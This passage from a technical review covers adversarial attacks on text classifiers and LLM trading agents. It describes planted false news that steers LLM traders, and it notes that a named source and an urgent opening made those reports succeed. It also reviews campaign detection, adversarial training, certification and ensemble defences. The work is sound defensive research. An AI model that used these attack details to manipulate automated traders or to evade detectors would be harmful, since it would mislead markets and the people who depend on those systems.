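In a further test on three stocks, Wang and Saxena added up to 240 ordinary headlines to the feed, and the false item still succeeded every time. Adding one post that scores −0.90 to 240 posts that average +0.10 would lower a simple average only to about +0.096. A language model that reads the whole feed can base its decision on the single most dramatic item, so more genuine posts may not dilute an attack on it. But the extra headlines were general market news recycled from a pool of 12, and none contradicted the false report. A denial from the company might have had more effect.

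Removing either the named source or the urgent opening from the report of the arrest lowered its success rate from 100% to 0%. Wang and Saxena conclude that the trader responds to signs of credibility rather than to evidence. They tested these changes on only one stock, with five runs for each version, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

#### Stronger models and more realistic posts

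The main experiment used a cheap model from 2024 and marked the false item as adversarial, which should have made it easier to resist. Wang and Saxena also tested 12 of the most effective items as ordinary, unmarked headlines on four models from three companies. These headlines changed between 46% and 72% of decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every marked item but changed its decision in 46% of the unmarked trials.

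GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, changed its decision in 45% of trials with five strong attacks, compared with 44% for the older GPT-4o. Newer models might do better, but reasoning alone offers limited protection. A model can notice that a fake indicator panel contradicts the market data, but a well-written false report may not contradict anything the model can see.

An attack that changes a trader's decisions doesn't always lose the trader money. In a two-month simulation with six stocks, the attacker could influence what the trader bought and sold, but not how the market moved afterward. Repeated false good news left the trader $1,309 better off on average, because it bought stocks that then rose. Repeated false bad news cost it $309 on average.

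#### Does a team of models resist better?

Wang and Saxena then replaced the single trader with teams of language models. They used eight stocks and one example of each kind of false content, so the results differ slightly from those above.

| Arrangement | Average success rate | Success rate of the "several sources" text |
|---|---|---|
| One trader | 75% | 88% |
| A chain: news analyst, risk evaluator, trader | 28% | 53% |
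| A star: three analysts report to an aggregator, which advises a trader | 9% | 10% |
| A debate: three analysts exchange views twice, then a trader decides | 74% | 88% |

Debate among the analysts gave almost no protection. They started from the same false report, and their discussion turned it into an apparent consensus for the trader to follow.

In the star layout, the aggregator compares reports on the company's finances, price trends and news sentiment, then gives the trader a cautious summary instead of the original claim. The false story still appeared in at least one model's output in every run, but the trader usually didn't act on it.

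The same caution might lead a team to ignore a true report of an arrest, and the 9% figure doesn't distinguish careful checking from a general reluctance to act on news. Wang and Saxena found that the star traded as often as the single trader when there was no attack. But only one of the eight stocks led to a trade in either case, so the comparison could miss a modest difference, and it didn't include genuine breaking news.

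The same difficulty affects any filter that examines only the text. If a true report and a false one use the same words, the filter treats them alike, so blocking more false reports also blocks more true ones. Wang and Saxena recommend checking where a claim came from, looking for confirmation in independent feeds and limiting how much the trader can stake on one unconfirmed item. But waiting for confirmation takes time, and a genuine scoop has no second source at first.

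### Finding coordinated posts

A check that processes one post at a time gives 20 complaints the same scores whether they come from 20 customers or from one person with 20 accounts. To tell these cases apart, an operator has to compare the posts, including their wording, timing and authors.

Assenmacher, Adam and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards Real-Time and Unsupervised Campaign Detection in Social Media* that finding campaigns is more useful than judging single accounts, but is harder and takes more computing power. Their approach groups similar posts as they arrive, so it doesn't need a large collection of known campaigns to train on.

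#### Similar wording and similar behaviour

One way to find copied messages is to convert each post into an embedding, link every pair with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and look for tightly connected groups. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* used this method on tweets and found 14,213 campaign tweets with the hashtag #StopTheSteal and 11,905 with #Plandemic. Requiring at least five posts per campaign reduced these counts to 2,276 and 1,563, so the number an operator finds depends heavily on how a campaign is defined.

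A language model can reword every copy, which may push many pairs below the 0.9 threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more paraphrases but also group people independently discussing the same earnings report.

An account's behaviour is harder to disguise by rewording than its text is. Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs*, identify state-sponsored accounts from the sequence of things they share and the reactions they get, without using the text. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* found similar patterns in fake grassroots campaigns from several continents. The proposed explanation is that people who post for an employer have little reason to invent distinct personalities or vary what they do. That may become less reliable as language models make it easy to give every account its own voice,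 though the accounts would still need to deliver the same message.

#### Combining weak signals

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) combines a detector of AI-written messages with an analysis by time, user and topic. Grimme planted GPT-written messages in real social media streams, and RoBERTa was the best of several models at detecting them. The combined method clearly recovered the planted campaigns. In posts about the 2024 US presidential election, it detected growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity.

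Grouping posts can help even when individual flags are unreliable. Suppose a detector flags 60% of AI-written posts and 5% of ordinary ones, and an attacker adds 20 AI-written posts to a feed of 200 ordinary ones. The detector flags 12 of the attacker's posts and 10 of the others, so nearly half its flags are wrong. But if all 220 posts were ordinary, we would expect only 11 flags, and 22 or more would occur in about 2 in 1,000 such feeds. The operator therefore has good reason to examine the feed, despite being unsure about any single post.

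This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, but many people might quote the same stiffly written press release, and the detector could flag all their posts. An operator who checked 1,000 topics every hour would also get about two false alarms an hour by chance alone.

The election results are harder to judge than those from the planted campaigns, because there is no complete list of the real campaigns to compare them with. A method that starts from AI-written text could also miss a campaign that people wrote by hand, or mistake honest users who tidy their posts with a chatbot for part of a campaign. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) instead first identifies coordinated accounts, then examines their topics and use of AI. Its detector of AI-written text had a precision of 87% to 97% in validation. The researchers favoured precision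 to avoid accusing legitimate users, which meant missing more AI-written posts.

An attacker who knows about these checks can use more accounts, vary the wording and spread the posts over several days. This takes more effort, and spreading out the posts weakens their effect on an index that reacts to sudden changes.

An operator who suspects coordination can reduce the weight of a group of posts without deleting them. If the 20 negative posts in the earlier example counted as a single post, the average would fall only from +0.10 to about +0.095. But if the posts came from 20 separate customers who had bought the same faulty product, counting them as one would hide most of a genuine fall in sentiment.

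## Adversarial training on altered reviews

Unlike cleaning text or grouping similar posts, adversarial training changes the classifier by training it on altered texts with their original labels. If TextFooler swaps words in a negative review so that the classifier labels it positive, developers add the altered review to the training data as a negative one. The classifier may then learn to ignore such swaps.

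Adversarial training has shown some benefit in most tests, but how much depends heavily on the test. A retrained classifier may correctly label the texts that fooled the original classifier and still mislabel new texts altered to fool it.

### Attacking once or at every step

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If an attack lowers that probability from 0.97 to 0.46, the loss rises from 0.03 to 0.78.

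The simpler form of adversarial training is data augmentation. Developers attack a trained classifier once, add the altered texts to the training data and train again. For a text x with label y and an altered version x′, training then minimises

loss(x, y) + α × loss(x′, y)

where α controls how much the altered texts count. But those texts target the old weights, and the new model may have different weak points.

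The min-max form looks for the worst allowed change at every training step, using the model as it is at that moment:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(x′, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, and S(x) is the set of versions of x that an attacker may use. The maximum finds the most damaging version, and the minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the damage.

Finding that maximum takes far too long with words. A text of N words with M possible replacements each has (M + 1)ᴺ − 1 altered versions (Yoo and Qi, 2021, *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*). A 20-word sentence with eight synonyms per word has about 12 quintillion altered versions. Practical search programs try only a tiny fraction of them, but some still run the model tens of thousands of times to produce one example.

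Many researchers avoid this search by changing the word vectors, the lists of numbers that the network receives in place of words. A number can change by a tiny amount, and the gradient shows which direction raises the loss fastest. The program takes a small step in that direction, recalculates the gradient and steps again. If the total change δ exceeds a limit ε, the program shrinks it back to the limit. The formula becomes

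min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(X + δ, y) ]

where X is the text's word vectors and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. A few steps replace the search through synonyms. The drawback is that the changed vectors rarely match any real word, so the model trains against changes that no attacker could type.

### Choosing which altered texts to add

Yin and colleagues tested data augmentation on SST-2, a collection of short sentences from film reviews. They trained BERT on 80% of the training sentences and attacked the rest with TextFooler, which gave them 11,199 altered sentences. They split these into quarters, retrained BERT with either the full set or one of the quarters, and ran TextFooler again on each new model.

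They chose the quarters using two kinds of uncertainty. Data uncertainty is high if hiding random words lowers the classifier's confidence in its label. Model uncertainty is high if switching off random parts of the network makes the label vary. The last column below is clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered text) multiplied by the share of attacks that fail.

| Altered sentences added | Clean accuracy | TextFooler's success rate | Accuracy under attack |
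|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 94.31% | 5% |
| All 11,199 | 92.4% | 87.36% | 12% |
| Low data, high model uncertainty (2,799) | 92.9% | 85.05% | 14% |
| High data, high model uncertainty (2,799) | 91.9% | 87.07% | 12% |
| High data, low model uncertainty (2,800) | 92.4% | 88.59% | 11% |
| Low data, low model uncertainty (2,800) | 91.7% | 90.62% | 9% |

The best quarter did 2.3 points better than the full set. With only about 800 test sentences, that could be chance, although the same quarter also did best when Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger version of TextFooler. The fall from 94% to 87% is too large to be chance, but even the best model classifies only about one sentence in seven correctly under attack.

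Some of the altered sentences may have taught BERT the wrong sentiment, because they kept their original labels after their meaning changed. When Yin and colleagues asked online workers to relabel TextFooler's SST-2 sentences, the results implied that about one in five had changed sentiment.

The stronger version of TextFooler keeps altering a text after the label flips, until the model is at least 90% confident in the wrong label. Training the model on texts from this version reduced the version's success rate from 88.7% to about 77%, while training on texts from ordinary TextFooler reduced it only to 82.3%. Ordinary TextFooler succeeded 87.2% of the time after training on its own texts, and 90.2% after training on the stronger version's texts. So the protection carried over only partly, even between two versions of the same program.

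### Old altered texts and new attacks

Yoo and Qi's method, A2T, falls between data augmentation and the min-max form. Before each pass through the training data, it attacks the current model and adds altered texts equal to 20% of the original set. Its attack is faster than TextFooler, taking 5,988 seconds on 1,000 IMDB reviews compared with 17,268. It uses the gradient to calculate the importance of all the words at once, instead of deleting each word in turn, and it checks similarity with a smaller model.

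Yoo and Qi tested the retrained BERT on texts that had already fooled ordinary BERT and ran new attacks on it. The two tests gave very different results with TextFooler.

| Reviews | Old altered texts that retrained BERT labels correctly | New attack's success on ordinary BERT | New attack's success on retrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.0% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| Yelp | 87.2% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
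| Rotten Tomatoes | 57.6% | 91.6% | 90.6% |

After A2T training, a new attack still succeeds on two thirds of the IMDB reviews, and on Yelp it succeeds slightly more often than before. Testing only the old texts would miss this and make it seem that A2T had nearly solved the problem for both datasets.

Adversarial training protected best against the attack used in training, whose success rate on IMDB fell from 42.9% to 12.7%. It also made other word-swapping attacks on IMDB less successful, lowering the success rate of PWWS from 87.5% to 70.9% and of BAE from 60.5% to 46.7%. On Rotten Tomatoes, both rates fell by less than two percentage points.

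A2T did not lower clean accuracy on any of the three collections. On IMDB, accuracy rose from 93.97% to 94.49%. When Yoo and Qi used BERT to choose candidate replacement words, accuracy fell to 93.05%, probably because some replacements changed the meaning.

Some of the benefit may come simply from more varied training data. Training on reviews translated into German and back, without any adversarial examples, reduced the success rate of A2T's attack on IMDB from 42.9% to 33.1%.

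### Comparing defences under the same rules

Early papers on defences were hard to compare because they let attackers change different numbers of words and send different numbers of queries. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested eleven defences for BERT under the same limits. On IMDB, an attack could change at most 10% of the words and choose from at most 50 synonyms for each. The table shows the accuracy of models trained in four ways, each under new attacks made against that model. TextBugger combines misspellings with word swaps.

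| Training | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Data augmentation | 91.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB (small changes to word vectors) | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ (larger changes) | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++, developed by Li, Xu and colleagues, removes the limit ε and takes more steps, so the model trains against a wider range of changes. It was the best of the eleven methods against all three attacks on IMDB, although it used none of them in training. But with too many steps, accuracy falls again, perhaps because the changed vectors no longer resemble the original text.

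The benchmark also shows how much a defence can gain from knowing the attacker's synonyms. ASCC, which trains on blends of each word's vector and its synonyms' vectors, kept 39.0% accuracy under TextFooler on news articles when it used the same synonym list as the attack, but 28.2% when it used a different list. The lower figure is more realistic because a real defender can't choose the attacker's list.

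### Later defences

#### Penalising sensitivity

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, don't train on altered texts. They add a penalty to the loss that makes the model less sensitive to its input. For each output i and input number j, they calculate a bound Mᵢⱼ on how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the input numbers change by δ, then

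|change in output i| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

Training reduces the usual loss along with a penalty equal to the sum of these bounds. The table shows IMDB accuracy with ordinary training, then with the penalty. PSO, like GeneticAttack, is a slow but thorough search for word swaps.

| Model | Clean | PWWS | GeneticAttack | PSO | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 89.7% → 90.2% | 0.6% → 76.3% | 2.6% → 76.6% | 1.4% → 84.3% | – |
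| Two-way LSTM | 89.1% → 89.6% | 0.2% → 76.8% | 1.6% → 77.8% | 0.3% → 84.3% | – |
| BERT | 92.1% → 92.1% | – | – | – | 10.3% → 90.6% |

These results are much better than those from adversarial training, and the method doesn't train on any of the four attacks. Bouri and Saoud apparently ran each attack on the protected models. But the BERT result is surprisingly good, because the penalty seems to apply only to a small network that processes BERT's output, and a synonym could still change that output a great deal.

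One possible explanation is that the penalty hides the model's weak points without removing them. TextFooler uses changes in the model's probabilities to guide its search, so when those probabilities barely move, it can miss a combination of swaps that would flip the label. Testing the model on swaps that had already fooled an unprotected BERT would help settle this.

The comparison with other defences is also uncertain because the figures for ordinary BERT and FreeLB++ match those in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, which limited TextFooler to changing 10% of the words, while Bouri and Saoud used the attack's default settings. Their method did less well on S4, a newer kind of network, where accuracy under three attacks ranged from 42.6% to 52.6%. It also covers only replaced words, not added or deleted ones.

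#### Reversing known swaps

Enhos and colleagues propose a defence that uses their attack's dictionaries of harmful swaps in reverse, without changing the classifier's weights. It runs a spelling checker, looks for words that an attacker might have put in, and changes them back. If several words qualify, it makes several restored versions and takes the majority label across these and the original text. If the vote is tied, it reverses the original label, because many possible swaps suggest an attack.

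The classifier's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews was 91.9%. Enhos and colleagues report its performance under attack as an F1 score, which combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of positive reviews the classifier finds. The F1 score was 97.4 for TextFooler, 95.4 for TextBugger, 92.4 for BERT-Attack and 88.4 for PWWS.

However, they reused altered texts from their earlier tests of the attacks, so none of the attacks were adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew the dictionary could use swaps it doesn't contain. The strong result for TextFooler is also unsurprising, since the dictionary came from a modified TextFooler.

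The defence reversed only 22.1% of the attackers' swaps. That may be enough against an attack that stops as soon as the label flips, because undoing a single swap can restore the original label. It might not be enough against an attack that continues until the classifier is confident in the wrong label.

The dictionary also has to come from the model it protects. When Enhos and colleagues used BERT's dictionary to protect a convolutional network, accuracy on unaltered reviews was only 62.3%, compared with 90.5% for a dictionary made from that network. Restoring ordinary reviews with the wrong dictionary turns some of them into texts that the classifier gets wrong.

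#### Six attacks on Arabic tweets

Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, tested adversarial training on five sentiment classifiers with a wider range of attacks. The training lowered clean accuracy by about one or two points, from an average of 93.8%, and took 25% to 40% longer. The table shows their results averaged over the five models.

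| Attack | Accuracy before adversarial training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding vowel marks | 44% | 55% |
| Swapping similar-looking letters | 45% | 56% |
| Changing spelling to suit another dialect | 79% | 88% |
| Replacing important words | 62% | 81% |
| Replacing conjunctions | 69% | 78% |
| Paraphrasing | 18% | 58% |

Accuracy improved most on paraphrases, but this gain is the least impressive. The five retrained models scored between 48% and 67%, and guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. The 18% accuracy before training is also strange, because every model received the same paraphrases and nobody had chosen them to fool a particular model. The paraphrasing program was built to summarise, so it may have removed some of the opinions.

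Deleting the added vowel marks would be a better remedy than adversarial training. The original tweets contained none, so deletion would restore the text exactly.

Alajmi and colleagues don't say which altered texts they trained on or whether they generated new attacks after training. If they trained on all six kinds, the results don't show whether the training protects against an unfamiliar attack. If they tested on the old altered texts, the gains could shrink against new attacks as sharply as they did for A2T.

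#### Added text

A model trained to resist word swaps may still be fooled by added text, such as the hidden phrase "losses and layoffs". *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested this on models that rank search results or rate chatbot answers. Training against gradient-guided token swaps or changes to word vectors did not reliably protect the models from inserted content, and sometimes made them more vulnerable to it. Training on inserted content helped most, but gave less protection against other attacks. Training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent gains. Sentiment classifiers might behave differently, but these results are a reason to test each kind of attack separately.

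### What a guarantee covers

Accuracy under attack can fall whenever somebody invents a better attack. A certified guarantee is a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the classifier's label for a particular text. *S-GBT* (2026) gives the usual definition for synonyms. If S(x) contains every version of x that replaces words with synonyms from a fixed list, the guarantee is that

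f(x′) = f(x) = y for every x′ in S(x)

This covers every combination of listed synonyms, including the quintillions that no program could try, but not unlisted synonyms, misspellings or added sentences.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is one way to prove such a guarantee. It starts with the range of values that a word's synonyms can produce and calculates the widest possible range after each layer of the network. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, no substitution of those synonyms can change the prediction. These ranges grow quickly, and training a model to keep them narrow reduces its accuracy. In Bouri and Saoud's tests, IBP reduced clean accuracy on IMDB from 89.7% to 81.7% for the convolutional network and from 89.1% to 77.6% for the LSTM.

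Papers sometimes report measured robustness as certified robustness. Bouri and Saoud's introduction gives a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, 16.7 points above IBP, but their results give the same figure and lead for the LSTM's measured accuracy under the PSO attack. A different attack could produce a lower accuracy.

#### A certified radius

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies large language models without access to their weights. It guarantees that the label will stay the same if no more than a certain number of words, called the radius, are changed. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The program then makes 1,000 copies, keeping some words in each and replacing the rest with similar ones. It groups the copies by meaning, discards those outside the largest group, and takes a majority vote on the label.

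Suppose a shortened review has ten words and each copy keeps three. If an attacker changes one word, 30% of the copies will keep it. If the attacker changes two, 53% will keep at least one of them. In the worst case, all these copies switch to the wrong label. If at least 95% of the copies originally voted for the correct label, at least 65% will still do so after one change, which is a majority, but only 42% are guaranteed to after two. The certified radius is therefore one word.

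CluCERT multiplies the worst-case loss of votes by a factor γ between 0 and 1, because a copy may keep its label even when it contains a changed word. With γ = 0.8, the correct label would keep 52% of the votes after two changes, and the radius would rise to two. But the guarantee covers the second change only if 0.8 is high enough for every possible change, including untested ones.

The guarantee also holds with 95% confidence, because the program samples the copies at random. It applies only to the shortened text, so it doesn't cover edits that change which words the language model removes. The calculation assumes that a changed word has no influence on copies that don't keep it. But if the program replaces that word with one of its synonyms, the attacker's choice of word still affects the copy, which seems to be a gap in the proof.

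With ChatGPT-3.5, the average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 on longer news articles. TextFooler changed about three words in a typical Rotten Tomatoes sentence, which is about as long as one from SST-2. Wang and colleagues also tested attacks on Vicuna, an open model. Its clean accuracy on SST-2 was 91.0%, but TextBugger succeeded 41.3% of the time and DeepWordBug 31.2%. These results are consistent with the certificates, which were for ChatGPT-3.5 and allow the label to change once an attacker goes beyond the radius.

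A larger radius isn't always better for sentiment, because CluCERT's definition covers any replacement word, not only synonyms. If a classifier labels "the food was good" positive with a radius of one, it must also label "the food was bad" positive. A guarantee based on a synonym list avoids this problem if none of the listed substitutions changes the opinion.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. At 1,000 copies per text, certifying the ECB's eight million Reddit posts would require eight billion classifications. An operator might certify only the few texts that strongly affect a decision, such as a headline about to trigger a trade.

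## Comparing the answers of different classifiers

Adversarial training is meant to make a single classifier harder to fool. In an ensemble, the other classifiers can correct the one that was fooled, and disagreement among them can flag the text as possibly adversarial.

*SEPP* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2021) tests both uses on film reviews. Its classifiers are dated, but the experiment shows how much the result depends on which classifier the attacker chose.

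### How SEPP finds the fooled classifier

SEPP stands for "similarity estimation of predicted probabilities". Its main version uses five classifiers: a convolutional network, a two-way LSTM, and the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Nguyen-Son and colleagues trained all five on IMDB reviews, then attacked the convolutional network with PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet.

One reviewer wrote that *Caddyshack II* was nothing compared with the original film. The PWWS attack changed "script" to "hand" and "ace" to "genius" in this review. The table shows each classifier's probability that the review is negative, before and after the changes. The last column is for a different, unaltered negative review that the convolutional network misclassified.

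| Classifier | Original review | Altered review | Another review, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Two-way LSTM | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| RoBERTa | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| XLNet | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Variance | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

SEPP takes the label one classifier chose and measures the gap between that classifier's probability for the label and each of the others'. After the attack, the convolutional network gives "positive" a probability of 0.68 and the LSTM gives it 0.11, a gap of 0.57. The gaps to the other three are 0.46, 0.45 and 0.35, and all four other classifiers choose "negative". Before the attack, no gap was larger than 0.17 and all five classifiers chose the same label.

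SEPP calculates these gaps for each classifier in turn. A small neural network uses them to predict which classifier is the victim, and a second one predicts whether the victim's label is wrong. If so, SEPP uses the average prediction of the other four classifiers instead. Here that average is 0.78 negative, which restores the right label. Nguyen-Son and colleagues also trained a network on the same gaps to tell altered reviews from originals.

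### How well SEPP corrected the labels

The attack reduced the convolutional network's accuracy from 88.9% to 22.9%, and SEPP raised it to 94.0%. The table compares these results with other defences and with an attack on the LSTM.

| Method | Unaltered reviews | Attack on the convolutional network | Attack on the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim alone | 88.9% (LSTM: 87.0%) | 22.9% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial training | 88.4% (LSTM: 86.0%) | 89.6% | 86.6% |
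| Average of the five classifiers | 95.0% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Majority vote | 96.0% | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| SEPP, trained on attacks on the other network | 96.3% | 90.9% | 93.5% |
| SEPP, trained on attacks on the victim | 96.6% | 94.0% | 94.1% |

SEPP's lead over a plain average is small, and it depends partly on knowing in advance which classifier will be attacked. When SEPP had trained only on attacks on the LSTM, it scored 90.9% against attacks on the convolutional network, which was lower than the plain average's score.

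Much of the improvement comes from adding better classifiers that the attack did not target. RoBERTa scored 96.5% on unaltered reviews. Pairing it with the convolutional network gave 95.7% under attack, better than all five classifiers together, while pairing the LSTM with the convolutional network gave 68.0%. An operator with access to RoBERTa may therefore have little reason to include the convolutional network.

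The altered texts apparently targeted the original, undefended network, so a new attack on the retrained network, or on all five classifiers together, would be a harder test.

### What the 96.3% detection rate measures

SEPP's reported detection rate of 96.3% is its accuracy on 3,316 reviews, half of them altered and half the originals, not its true positive rate. Its false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 7.4%, depending on how many of the errors were false alarms.

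Nguyen-Son and colleagues chose their reviews in a way that builds much of the disagreement into the test. Every altered review had fooled the convolutional network, and the network had labelled every original correctly. Suppose an operator's rule is to flag a review whenever RoBERTa and the convolutional network give different labels. When RoBERTa is right, it disagrees with the network on an altered review and agrees with it on an original, so the rule gives the correct result in both cases. When RoBERTa is wrong, the rule gives the wrong result. The rule's accuracy on this test therefore equals RoBERTa's accuracy at labelling sentiment.

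The other classifiers mostly kept the right label, which is informative because the altered reviews could have fooled them too. But the test leaves out the ordinary reviews that the convolutional network gets wrong, and these can look just like attacks. The two misclassified reviews in the first table have the same variance, although only one was altered. The accuracies of the two classifiers imply that RoBERTa is right and the convolutional network wrong on at least 7.7% of ordinary reviews. An alarm that flagged all of these would have a false positive rate of at least 7.7%. This doesn't matter for correcting labels, because a wrong label needs correcting whatever caused it.

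One clear advantage of comparing classifiers over looking for suspicious words is that an ensemble doesn't need to have seen a swap before to disagree about it. PWWS often reuses the same swaps, so a detector can memorise them. Nguyen-Son and colleagues trained RoBERTa to recognise altered reviews directly, and it scored 95.0%. When they allowed no repeated swaps, it scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, while SEPP scored 89.6% and a simple vote 89.1%. RoBERTa also had far fewer training examples in the second test, which may explain part of its drop.

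#### Attacking BERT instead

The method also worked with the LSTM as the victim model, with a detection accuracy of 97.6%. But the LSTM and the convolutional network were the two weakest classifiers in the ensemble.

Results were much worse when the attack targeted BERT. The ensemble had six classifiers and labelled short film-review sentences from SST-2. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 88.6% to 2.3%. SEPP raised it to 63.4%, compared with 58.0% for a plain average. Against misspellings from DeepWordBug, SEPP reached 55.7% and the average 54.6%. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/88, which suggests that the test set had only 88 sentences and that SEPP beat the average against DeepWordBug by one sentence.

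A majority vote scored 43.2% under TextFooler. On most of the sentences, at least three of the six classifiers must therefore have been wrong, although the attack targeted only BERT. This may be partly because some of the word swaps changed the sentiment. Another likely reason is that three of the other classifiers, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, are closely related to BERT.

### Which differences between classifiers matter

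Classifiers can differ in how they split text into tokens, how they process the tokens and what data they learned from. Each difference could stop an attack on one classifier from working on another. Two tokenisers can split the same misspelling differently. A convolutional network can rely on a few short phrases, while BERT relates every word to all the others, so changing one word may affect BERT less. Two classifiers trained on different texts may not learn the same false associations, such as the one FinBERT learned between "fell" and bad news.

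In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested several of these differences with 63 classifiers. They trained pairs of classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights, and measured how often a text that fooled one also fooled the other (the transfer rate). Then they changed one part of the design at a time. The table shows how many percentage points the transfer rate fell on film reviews after each change.

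| Difference between the classifiers | Fall with PWWS | Fall with GeneticAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (words, pieces of words or characters) | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Type of network | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Source of the word vectors | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The order is the same for both attacks, but the drops are much smaller with GeneticAttack. This may be because diversity protects less against that attack or because its texts rarely transfer in the first place, but the averages don't show which.

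Transfer also depends on the direction. On news articles, 16.9% of the texts that fooled convolutional networks also fooled classifiers from the BERT family, but 34.8% transferred the other way. Within the BERT family, the rate was 39.6%. This fits SEPP's results, where attacks on the convolutional network mostly did not affect the stronger classifiers, while attacks on BERT affected both related classifiers and the weaker networks.

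The effect of using different training data remains largely untested. Yuan and colleagues trained all the classifiers for a task on the same standard collection, as Nguyen-Son and colleagues did with IMDB. Some classifiers had first been trained on large general collections, and these resisted transferred attacks better, but neither group varied the sentiment training data alone. If every classifier learns the same misleading pattern from the same reviews, changing the tokeniser may not make them disagree.

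#### Changing only the size of the word vectors

In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) compared classifiers with a smaller difference between them. They trained ten LSTMs that represented each word with 100 to 1,100 numbers, then attacked each with a version of TextFooler. On IMDB, the attacked network's accuracy was 22% to 33%, while the other nine had accuracies of 68% to 86% on the same texts.

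They concluded that an attack works well only on a network with the same vector size. However, most attacks failed even between networks with vectors of 900 and 950 numbers, which suggests that size may not be the cause. Two networks with the same vector size but different random starting weights might also resist each other's attacks, but the study didn't test this.

Voting didn't help much either. Averaged over the ten attacks, a vote of five networks was 77.1% accurate, the same as the average single network that hadn't been attacked. The vote is still useful to an operator who doesn't know which network an attacker will choose. But Chattopadhyay and colleagues report only accuracy, not how many attacks the disagreement would flag or how many false alarms it would cause.

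### Training classifiers to disagree

SEPP uses whatever disagreement its classifiers happen to have. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, instead trained five image classifiers to agree on normal images and disagree on altered ones. They minimised

loss = average error on normal images + λ × average agreement on noisy copies

where λ controls how much agreement counts. To measure the agreement between two classifiers, they multiplied the two probabilities for each label and added the results. With two labels, classifiers that both return 0.9 and 0.1 have an agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If one reverses its answer, the agreement falls to 0.18.

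Each classifier ranks the possible labels for an image, giving 0 to the most likely, 1 to the next and so on. The program adds up the ranks for each label and flags the image if the lowest total is above a threshold. The table shows the share of images flagged, for handwritten digits and for small colour photos. Except in the last row, the attacker had full access to the ensemble but did not try to avoid being flagged.

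| Images | Digits flagged | Photos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| Harmless random noise | 30.4% | 39.2% |
| Attack with one large step | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Attack with many small steps | 99.7% | 48.8% |
| DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that works | 45.0% | 42.6% |
| C&W, which looks for a confident wrong answer | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| C&W by an attacker unaware of the defence | 3.4% | 6.4% |

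The last row is the most worrying because the ensemble flagged very few of those photos, yet labelled only 48.4% of them correctly, compared with 81.6% of unaltered photos. The classifiers must have agreed on a wrong label for many of the altered photos.

Bagnall and colleagues also tried attacks designed to increase agreement. The many-step attack on photos, with the right balance between causing errors and avoiding disagreement, lowered the detection rate from 48.8% to 27.1%, while the ensemble labelled only 26.4% correctly.

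This training would be hard to apply to text because words have no equivalent of faint random noise. A developer could add noise to the word vectors or use harmless typos and synonyms. But if typos affected the ensemble as noise affected the image classifiers, the ensemble would flag roughly a third of the posts that contained typos.

### Disagreement over ordinary text

Classifiers can disagree often even when nobody is attacking them. *Beyond Sentiment* (2026) compared FinBERT with LLaMA, a general language model from Meta, on financial news articles. The two models disagreed about whether an article was positive in 53.5% of cases. The rate was 39.4% for news about mergers and 67.4% for events that fitted none of the usual categories. Two coin tosses would differ only half the time, so the models were probably using different criteria for what counts as positive. Flagging every disagreement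 between them would be useless for detecting adversarial text, because it would flag more than half of ordinary articles.

People often disagree about the same texts as the models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, asked 13 language models and three doctoral students to classify texts from 14 political science studies. If p is the share of models that answer yes, they measured disagreement as

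2p(1 − p)

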